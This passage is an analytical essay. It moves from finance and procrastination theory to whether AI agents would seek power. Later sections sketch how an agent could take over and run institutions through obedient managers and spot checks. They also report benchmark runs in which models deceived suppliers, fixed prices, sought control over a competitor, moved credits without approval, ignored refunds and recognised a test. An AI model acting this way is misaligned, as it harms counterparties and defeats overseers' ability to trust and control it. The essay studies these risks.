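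Later studies disagree. Lie and Liu (2018), in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions*, found that investors reacted worse to buyers with more cash only when the buyer paid at least partly in its own shares. This suggests a different explanation, which is that investors may suspect shares are overpriced when a firm with plenty of cash still offers them. Gao and Mohamed (2018), in *Cash-rich acquirers do not always make bad acquisitions*, found that cash-rich buyers did better than others on average. The difference came from deals in the 1990s and 2000s, and from firms that had trouble raising money, which have good reason to save up for a deal they know to be promising. Bates and colleagues found no consistent evidence that conflicts between managers and shareholders explained the growth in cash.

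Jensen was probably right about the oil companies, and his argument probably applies to fewer firms than Harford's results suggested. The argument also depends on one party holding another's money. An agent that holds its own money doesn't have this problem, unless it has reason to distrust its own later decisions.

### When having options is a weakness

Jensen's remedy was for managers to give up some of their freedom. They can promise to pay out future cash by raising the dividend, but the promise is weak because they can cut the dividend later. If the firm instead gives shareholders debt in exchange for their shares, it has to make the payments or the debt holders can take it to bankruptcy court. Share prices rose by 21.9% over two days when firms announced swaps of debt for ordinary shares, and fell by 9.9% when they announced the reverse. Interest payments reduce a firm's tax bill, which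 explains some of this but, in Jensen's view, not all of it.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling made the more general point that someone can gain an advantage over others by giving up options. Suppose a widget factory costs 1,600 and is worth 2,200 to a firm that has the market to itself, but only 1,000 to each of two competing firms. A firm with 1,600 in the bank announces that it will build a factory whatever anyone else does. A rival has no reason to believe this, because once the rival has built its own factory, the firm would lose 600 by building another. The firm will therefore keep its cash, and the rival will make a profit of 600.

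If the firm builds first and cannot sell the factory, it will keep making widgets even if a rival enters. The rival would then lose 600, so it stays out. But if the firm could sell the factory for the full 1,600, the rival might hope to drive the firm out of the market. Being able to sell the factory could only help when the firm had no rival to consider, but here it can cost the firm its profit.

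Liquid wealth also attracts requests. Someone with $20,000 in the bank can't honestly tell her cousin that she has nothing to lend, but she could if the money were in a half-built house. The oil companies faced similar pressure to part with their cash. Under threat of takeover, Phillips and Unocal each spent more than $4 billion buying back their own shares. Jensen saw this as a gain for shareholders, but it left managers with less money to use as they liked.

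Specialised assets are often better at a particular job, too. Suppose a machine that can make any of ten goods earns 70 a year, while one that can make only widgets earns 100 if widgets are in demand and nothing otherwise. The owner should choose the specialised machine if she is more than 70% sure that widgets will be in demand. If she keeps her money until she is certain, she earns nothing from either machine in the meantime. Money also can't buy everything quickly. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, so a student who saves her money until she is sure of her vocation also delays the day she can operate.

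### The wine that keeps improving

An agent who waits until she is sure may never be sure. Even when she has nothing left to learn, waiting can go on indefinitely if what she holds keeps getting better. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle from a 1983 paper by the philosopher John Pollock. The puzzle is when the owner of a bottle of "EverBetter Wine", which improves forever, should drink it.

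If she is mortal, she should drink it before she dies. But suppose she will live forever, and the wine is worth *t*/(*t*+1) to her after *t* years. It is worth 0.5 after one year, 0.9 after nine and 0.99 after 99. Whenever she thinks about opening it, it will be better in another year:

$$\frac{t}{t+1}<\frac{t+1}{t+2}$$

If she always waits for this reason, she will never drink the wine and it will do her no good. She would have been better off drinking it at any time after the first moment.

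Her mistake is to compare drinking the wine now with drinking it next year, although she won't drink it next year either. Seeing this doesn't quite solve the problem. If she expects never to drink the wine, she should drink it now. But then she can expect to reason the same way next year and drink it then, so it is better to wait.

One way to avoid this is to compare whole policies instead of single years. "Always wait" is then the worst policy, since every policy in which she eventually drinks the wine is better. There is still no best policy, because opening the bottle a year later is always better. She has to accept a policy that is good enough, such as drinking the wine once it is worth 0.99. When that day comes, waiting longer will still be better, so she has to stick to the policy anyway or leave the bottle with a friend who has instructions to open it.

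The problem disappears if waiting has even a small downside. If the bottle has a 5% chance of breaking each year, she should drink it after four years. If the chance is 0.1%, she should drink it after 31. Even the effort of deciding can be enough. If she loses 0.01 each year by thinking about the bottle, she should drink it after nine years, by the same calculation that earlier gave nine as the best number of options to look at.

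A small holding cost won't end the waiting if the wine improves fast enough. If its value rises by 7% a year without limit, a 5% annual chance of breakage still leaves the expected value rising by about 1.7% a year. An owner who maximises expected value will keep waiting until the bottle eventually breaks. Money that earns interest can create the same problem, so an agent with a very long life and no urgent needs may need a stopping rule.

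Because money is divisible, someone who can't decide when to spend her savings can spend a little every year, whereas the owner of the wine can open the bottle only once. Spending this way guarantees that she gets something from her savings, although the argument for waiting still applies to each dollar she spends.

### More options, more delay

People who know they will die put things off too. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, explain how having more options can make this worse. They assume that people are *present-biased*, which means they give extra weight to how they feel now. At time *t*, such a person's utility is

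$$U_t=u_t+\beta\sum_{\tau>t}\delta^{\tau-t}u_\tau$$

where *u* is how well off she is in each period and *δ* is ordinary discounting. If *β* is below one, everything after today counts for less. Many such people are also overconfident, since they expect to be less biased in future than they are now.

In one of their examples, *β* is 0.6, *δ* is 0.8, and the person wrongly believes she will have no bias from tomorrow. She can do only one of two jobs, and only once. She might, for instance, have money to invest. The quick job is to take a friend's advice, which takes no effort. The careful job is to study the alternatives, which takes 40 units of effort but brings larger benefits in every later period. The table shows what each choice is worth to her today.

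| Benefit per period (quick, careful) | Quick job now | Careful job now | Better job next period | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 20 | 26.4 | 8 | 21.1 | The quick job, at once |
| 22, 40 | 52.8 | 56 | 57.6 | Nothing, ever |
| 44, 80 | 105.6 | 152 | 134.4 | The careful job, at once |

In the middle row, she wants to do the careful job but would rather start next period, since waiting is worth 57.6 to her and starting now is worth 56. Next period she faces the same numbers and puts it off again. Without the careful job, she would do the quick one at once, because it would be worth 52.8 now and only 42.2 if she waited a period. Adding the better option therefore means she never does either job and gets nothing.

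The example also shows that higher stakes can cause delay. When the benefits are small, she is content with the quick job. Doubling them makes her more ambitious, and she never acts. Doubling them again makes the careful job worth starting today.

O'Donoghue and Rabin apply this to a woman with $10,000 to save for 30 years. Her current account pays 1% interest, and she knows of another that pays 6%. She may leave the money where it is because she plans to look for an account that pays 6.2%. Over 30 years, $10,000 grows to about $13,500 at 1%, $57,400 at 6% and $60,800 at 6.2%. If her search takes much more than a year, she would have earned more by taking the 6% account at once. With only $1,000, she might have skipped the search and moved the money to the 6% account immediately.

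This is awkward for the postponement argument, because the woman with $10,000 has more resources and an easy way to improve her position, yet may do worse with each dollar than she would have done with $1,000. But she has this problem only because she is present-biased and overconfident. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that people who fully understand their own bias never delay a worthwhile job forever, because they would foresee the endless delay and act now. For anyone even slightly overconfident, though, there is some set of jobs that they will put off forever.

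If she can move money freely between accounts, she can put it in the 6% account today and keep looking. She is then less likely ever to find the 6.2% account, because delay costs her so little, but she also loses little by not finding it. Similarly, a liquid holding that earns a decent return makes endless postponement more likely but less harmful.

Somebody else can also make the first decision for her. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea of an American firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Among employees with similar time at the firm, 86% of those enrolled automatically took part, compared with 37% of those who had to sign up. But 61% of the automatically enrolled kept the default contribution of 3% of pay, all of it in a money market fund, which very few people chose for themselves. The default seems to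 have kept many of them from making a better choice.

### Putting off a hard choice

People also postpone choices because they can't find a good reason to prefer one option. In *Choice Under Conflict* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine a shop with a one-day sale of CD players. When the only offer was a Sony for $99, 66% said they would buy it and 34% would wait to learn more about other models. When the shop also had a better Aiwa player for $169, 27% chose each player and 46% chose to wait.

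People waited because choosing between the Sony and the good Aiwa involved a trade-off, not because there were two options. Keeping the money was an easy way to avoid that trade-off, although both sales would be over by the next day. When the alternative to the Sony was a poor Aiwa at its ordinary price of $105, the Sony looked like an obvious choice, and 73% bought it while only 24% waited.

*The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992) describes an experiment in which students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii, turn it down, or pay $5 to keep the offer open for two days. Among students told that they had passed, 54% would buy the holiday, as would 57% of those told that they had failed. Among those who would learn their result in two days, only 32% would buy it now, and 61% would pay the $5.

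Many of the students seem to have been willing to pay for news that wouldn't change their decision, which gives waiting no option value. Tversky and Shafir's explanation is that students who had passed could see the holiday as a reward and those who had failed could see it as a consolation, but those who didn't know had neither reason to go. Each version went to different students, so some may have wanted the holiday only after passing and others only after failing, and for them waiting would have been worth the $5.

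Deadlines help people avoid putting off a task. Tversky and Shafir offered students $5 to fill in and return a long questionnaire. Of those given five days, 60% returned it, compared with 42% of those given three weeks and 25% of those given no deadline.

### Investing now to give later

Some donors face a practical version of the wine problem when they choose between giving money to charity today and investing it to give more later. The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which the charity Founders Pledge set up in 2021, invests donations that it might not spend for decades or centuries.

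Suppose a donor has $1 million, and an operation that restores someone's sight costs $5,000. She can pay for 200 operations now. If her investments earn 5% a year and the price of an operation rises by 3% a year, she could pay for about 520 in 50 years or 1,370 in a century. She could also learn of a better use for the money in the meantime. The economist Philip Trammell adds that investment returns are partly a reward for patience. If most people would rather have money sooner, a donor who cares as much about people in a hundred years as about people today can profit from being more patient.

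There are also good arguments for giving now. The people who are blind today won't benefit from operations in a century. Giving can also grow in value, because someone who can see may earn more and send her children to school. If those benefits build up by more than about 2% a year, the donor does more good by paying for operations now. The best opportunities may also disappear as the world gets richer. The donor's successors may lose the money, spend it on themselves or come to care about something else.

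Suppose the chance of losing everything in one of these ways is 1% a year. A donor who waits 50 years can expect to pay for about 320 operations, and one who waits a century about 500, so waiting always looks better on average. But the fund has only a 37% chance of lasting a century, and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. A donor who decides each year by the expected number of operations alone will never give anything, like the owner of the wine that improves by 7% a year.

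American law partly solves the problem of endless waiting by requiring most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. A foundation that earns 5% can do this indefinitely, but it can't put off all its giving, however promising the future looks.

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen, with instructions to spend part of the money after 100 years and the rest after 200. By 1990 Boston's fund had grown to about $5 million and Philadelphia's to about $2 million. Both cities had started with the same sum and instructions, so most of the difference came from how they managed the money.

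## What the argument shows about power-seeking AI

Boston and Philadelphia only had to look after money that Franklin had already made. The worry about AI is that capable agents would acquire money, compute and other kinds of power for themselves. An agent can find something useful without trying to get it, so the claim that power is useful isn't enough to support this worry.

### Useful, pursued, pursued to catastrophe

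Thorstad distinguishes three claims: power would help with many goals, many agents will pursue it, and they will pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Bostrom inferred the second from the first, but Gallow and Thorstad both think it doesn't follow. Thorstad argues that the usual case for existential risk from power-seeking AI depends on the third claim, and that the leading arguments don't establish it.

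The postponement argument supports the first claim but does much less for the second. Suppose power is worth *V* to an agent, having it costs *D* in extra deliberation, trying to get it costs *C*, and the attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The agent should try only if

$$p(V-D)>C$$

Postponing choices lowers *D* and leaves the other three quantities alone. The table takes *V* to be 100.

| Chance of success | Cost of trying | Net value if *D* is 20 | Net value if *D* is 0 |
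|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | −4.2 | −4 |
| 50% | 45 | −5 | 5 |
| 90% | 5 | 67 | 85 |

The saving changes what the agent should do only in the middle row. Gallow's example of becoming a billionaire belongs in the first row. Trying would take too much of his time and he would probably fail, so learning that a billion dollars is easy to look after wouldn't change his mind.

Thorstad gives the example of a bank robbery with a high chance of success. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. *C* is enormous for him because of these concerns, not because of the trouble of deciding how to spend the money. An agent would pursue power to the point of catastrophe only if it cared so little about the consequences that it was willing to disempower humanity to get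 it.

Some people reply that a superintelligent agent would have to give up less to acquire power. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what an agent wants, so nobody can know that an agent would sacrifice little without knowing something about its desires. An agent that most wants to calculate the digits of π might not want to spend any time on anything else. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by collecting resources first. Agents with such narrow goals also have little deliberation to save. The π calculator, for example, would know at once what to run on a new data centre.

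Losses from deliberation could still matter to the third claim by limiting how much power an agent wants. The agent that lost 0.01 for each option it looked at wanted only nine options. If more power always brought more to decide, agents might lose interest in it long before they threatened anyone. The postponement argument weakens this limit for money and similar resources, but an agent would still need a reason to keep acquiring them.

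### What random desires favour

Gallow tests the second claim by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources.

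The bias against chance comes from how expected utility works. The value of an act *A* to Sia is the sum of how much she desires each outcome, *D(W)*, times its probability, *P_A(W)*. If her desires for different outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution, then the spread of this value across her possible desires is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

An act with a certain outcome has a spread of 1, and an act with an even chance of two outcomes has a spread of 0.71. Acts with a wider spread are more often the best available, and also more often the worst. Suppose Sia can have one outcome for certain, or choose either of two gambles that each give an even chance of two other outcomes. She will take the certain outcome about 37% of the time and each gamble about 32%. Gallow stresses that this kind of bias makes some acts more likely than others but doesn't make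 any act likely.

Sia's bias towards later choices seems to favour holding money, since holding it leads to more choices than spending it does. But her bias against chance may count against holding it. Gallow suggests that improving her own mind would leave more to chance, because she can't tell what she will choose afterwards. Keeping money until she has learned more seems to leave more to chance for the same reason.

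A bias towards more choices can lead Sia to risk her life. Gallow imagines that she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. With ten rounds she has eleven plans, because she can stop before any one of the rounds or play them all. She takes the safe option straight away in only one of these plans, so if she picks a plan and sticks to it, she will probably pull the trigger at least once.

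Thorstad makes a related objection to counting options. Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is a dead end. Thorstad adds Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem also implies that most reward functions favour going there. Its states could all be harmless, such as different ways of counting sheep, so designers could make a dangerous agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. This seems absurd because a sensible agent would notice that one way of counting sheep is much like another. But then the number of states is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, and the theorem is weaker evidence that agents would avoid shutdown.

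Many of the shop's 30 million bundles also differ by only an apple or two, so counting them overstates both how much better off the agent is with 20 credits and how much it has to think about.

Even if most possible goals favour gaining power, the goals an AI is likely to have may not. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes doesn't make it any more likely. He expects training to rule out many possible goals for a capable AI in the same way, even if the training is imperfect. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to the idea that agents pursue power by default, also says he hasn't shown that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

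### Near-absolute power

Tarsney's definitions of power leave many pairs of positions unranked, but he points out that this matters less when the amount of power is extreme. *Absolute power* is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that has it can get whatever it likes best, so no agent that maximises expected utility can prefer another position. Real agents won't have quite this much power, but small changes in the probabilities an agent can achieve make only small differences to its expected utility, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

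How much an agent would risk for near-absolute power depends on its other prospects. Suppose such power is worth 0.98 to an agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. The agent should accept up to a 90% chance of failure if it can otherwise expect 0.10, but no more than 3% if it can otherwise expect 0.95. So Tarsney makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good, or for whom seeking power has very large downsides.

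He thinks the prediction weakens in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't expect to get close to absolute power. If the agent with prospects of 0.10 could raise them only to 0.15, it should accept at most a one in three chance of failure. Seeking power in such a world also rules out things that some agents want, such as a quiet private life, so agents with different goals may choose differently.

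In Tarsney's sense of power, one person can have power without reducing anyone else's. He describes a group of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and won't defer, one person's power at least partly limits another's.

### Who would run it all

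The friends' power over the pizza takes no work to maintain, but near-absolute power over a world of less obliging people would. Money alone could hardly provide it, since money works only while other people accept it. The agent would need control of power stations, ports, farmland, courts and armies, which, unlike money in an account, need constant management. Someone has to match the supply of electricity to demand from moment to moment, and if nobody assigns berths at a port, ships soon queue outside. An agent that took over all this might face the new minister's problem thousands of times over.

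An agent that takes over a site can rely on the managers, who already know how to run it. If it takes over 10,000 sites whose managers each make 50 decisions a day, it can tell them all to carry on as before. That takes one decision and leaves the managers to make 500,000 a day. If they refer one decision in 10,000 to the agent, it has 50 to make each day.

The agent also has to check that the managers are obeying it, but this work needn't grow with the number of sites. If they disobey in 1% of their decisions, a random check of 300 decisions has a 95% chance of finding at least one case, whether the managers made ten thousand decisions or ten million. Such a check would be unlikely to find a small group secretly planning a revolt.

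Delegation is more useful for keeping power than for taking it. Managers who stand to lose their authority won't organise the takeover, so the agent would have to decide for itself which institutions to approach first, whom to trust and what to do when someone resisted. It couldn't postpone these decisions. It might delegate them to copies of itself, but it would still have to provide the copies' compute.

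Leaving things to managers also makes the agent's power less absolute, because they may refuse an unusual order. But as long as most of them would obey, the agent can overrule them whenever it likes and decide later what to use this authority for, much as someone with money in the bank can decide later what to buy. Such obedience seems plausible in institutions that already run well and whose staff accept the new owner, but much less so if the population is resisting.

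Gallow notes that other thinking beings tend to force decisions on an agent, so a future without people might offer Sia fewer choices. He uses this to question whether a bias towards more choices would lead her to eliminate humanity. This point is in tension with his objection about deliberation. If an agent finds choices a burden, people who keep forcing choices on it are a burden too, and delegating to them is less attractive.

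### Shopping from longer lists

Experiments with AI agents give some idea of how they handle more options. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which some AI agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wants one to three items, plus one or two features such as outdoor seating. Getting all of this is worth twice the average price of the items, and anything less is worth nothing. A customer whose meal usually costs $20 therefore gains $20 by buying the right meal at that price and loses $20 by buying the wrong one.

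In a market experiment with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, returning 100 search results instead of three reduced the customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Most of the models contacted only a few restaurants, however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but its choices didn't improve. The models also tended to accept the first offer. In a separate test, they chose it between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues suggest that with a longer list, agents talk to more unsuitable businesses, so the first offer is more likely to be bad.

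These results partly support both sides. The models' deliberation sets mostly stayed small, as the postponement argument requires, but a longer menu still made the outcome worse. Curated lists helped, as Gallow would expect. When the researchers gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may search better. The agents also had an order to fill and no reason to save, so the experiment covers only spending and doesn't show whether an agent would gather money for later.

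### Agents with money to manage

Other tests let agents accumulate resources. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine, charged them $2 a day, and scored them on their cash plus the wholesale value of their unsold stock. An agent that neither bought nor sold anything would run out of money after 250 days. Over five runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and o3-mini averaged $907, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task.

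Only one of those ten runs ended with more than $500 in cash. In its most profitable run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from its own storage, so its wealth piled up as unsold goods. Backlund and Petersson call this a degree of mismanagement. If Sonnet had wanted to keep its options open, it would have done better to hold the money.

*AutoVend* (2026) tests how well agents run a network of vending machines. Stock in the shared warehouse can go to any machine, but it earns nothing until someone makes a paid visit to put it on the shelves. The agent therefore has to decide how long to keep stock in the warehouse before committing it to a machine. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a program that followed fixed inventory rules.

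In the newer version of the vending machine test, the score is the bank balance after a simulated year, and the instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise it. Andon Labs, which runs the test, reports in *Vending-Bench 2* that GPT-6 Astra has averaged $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. Nobody can spend the balance once the year is over. The models accumulate money because their instructions make it the goal, so the results are not evidence that they would want money for purposes they hadn't chosen yet.

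An agent can also hold on to cash for reasons other than keeping its options open. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year. It had recognised the test, remembered details from the paper about it, and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed only small orders and so missed the wholesale discounts. Someone who saw only its accounts might have thought it was saving its money for a better opportunity.

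Real businesses raise the same difficulty. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think up businesses and run them for profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept some websites' terms of service. Keeping most of its money worked better over those 77 hours than anything the other models did, but this may have been caution or reluctance to act, and three days is too short to show whether it would have found a good use for the rest.

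An agent can also serve an assigned goal by keeping money for uses it hasn't decided on. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. An agent in that position has good reason to keep a reserve for the shop, even though it can't foresee which bills the reserve will pay. An agent that gathered more than its task could use would be stronger evidence of power-seeking.

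### Going beyond the task

Claude Fable 5 came closest to power-seeking in the vending machine tests. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* says the model planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The model also lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival quote, and in other business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

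This was a bid for power over someone else, but not for a general-purpose resource. Control over one competitor's supplies is useful for little besides setting that competitor's prices, and the agent has to keep supplying the competitor to maintain it. It was also a means to the profit that Fable 5 was instructed to make. Similarly, in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment, models that moved another team's cloud credits without approval were taking a shortcut to finish an assigned job.

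Power-seeking behaviour varies a lot between models given the same task. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but none in Opus 4.8, although it still joined some price cartels. Control over a competitor would have been just as useful to Opus 4.8 as to the others. This fits Thorstad's point that agents don't pursue everything that would help them, and suggests that training makes a large difference. But Opus 4.8 also made much less money than its predecessors, so the difference may be partly because it was worse at spotting opportunities. The restraint didn't last in later models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that none of the three colluded on prices but all of them deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, kept goods it hadn't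 paid for.

Thorstad is fairly optimistic about language models because they understand morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. But a model that can explain what is wrong with an action may still take it. In one run of a simulated business, Claude Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could break American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. This is a reason not to rely on moral understanding alone, but it is far from showing that a model would accept a catastrophe, particularly since the model may have known that the business was simulated.

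Opus 5 also gave a small sign that AI agents can treat thinking as a resource to save. In one run, it concluded that ignoring customers' refund emails would save money and tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. It paid $8.54 in refunds across six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

None of these experiments varied how much an agent would later have to decide about the resources it gained. Researchers could test this directly by offering agents, at a small price, credits they can't use in their present task, and telling some agents that the credits will later buy any of five things and others that they will buy any of 500. If Gallow's objection applies to these agents, at least some of them should pay less for the credits with the longer list, and the difference should shrink when they can put off reading the list.
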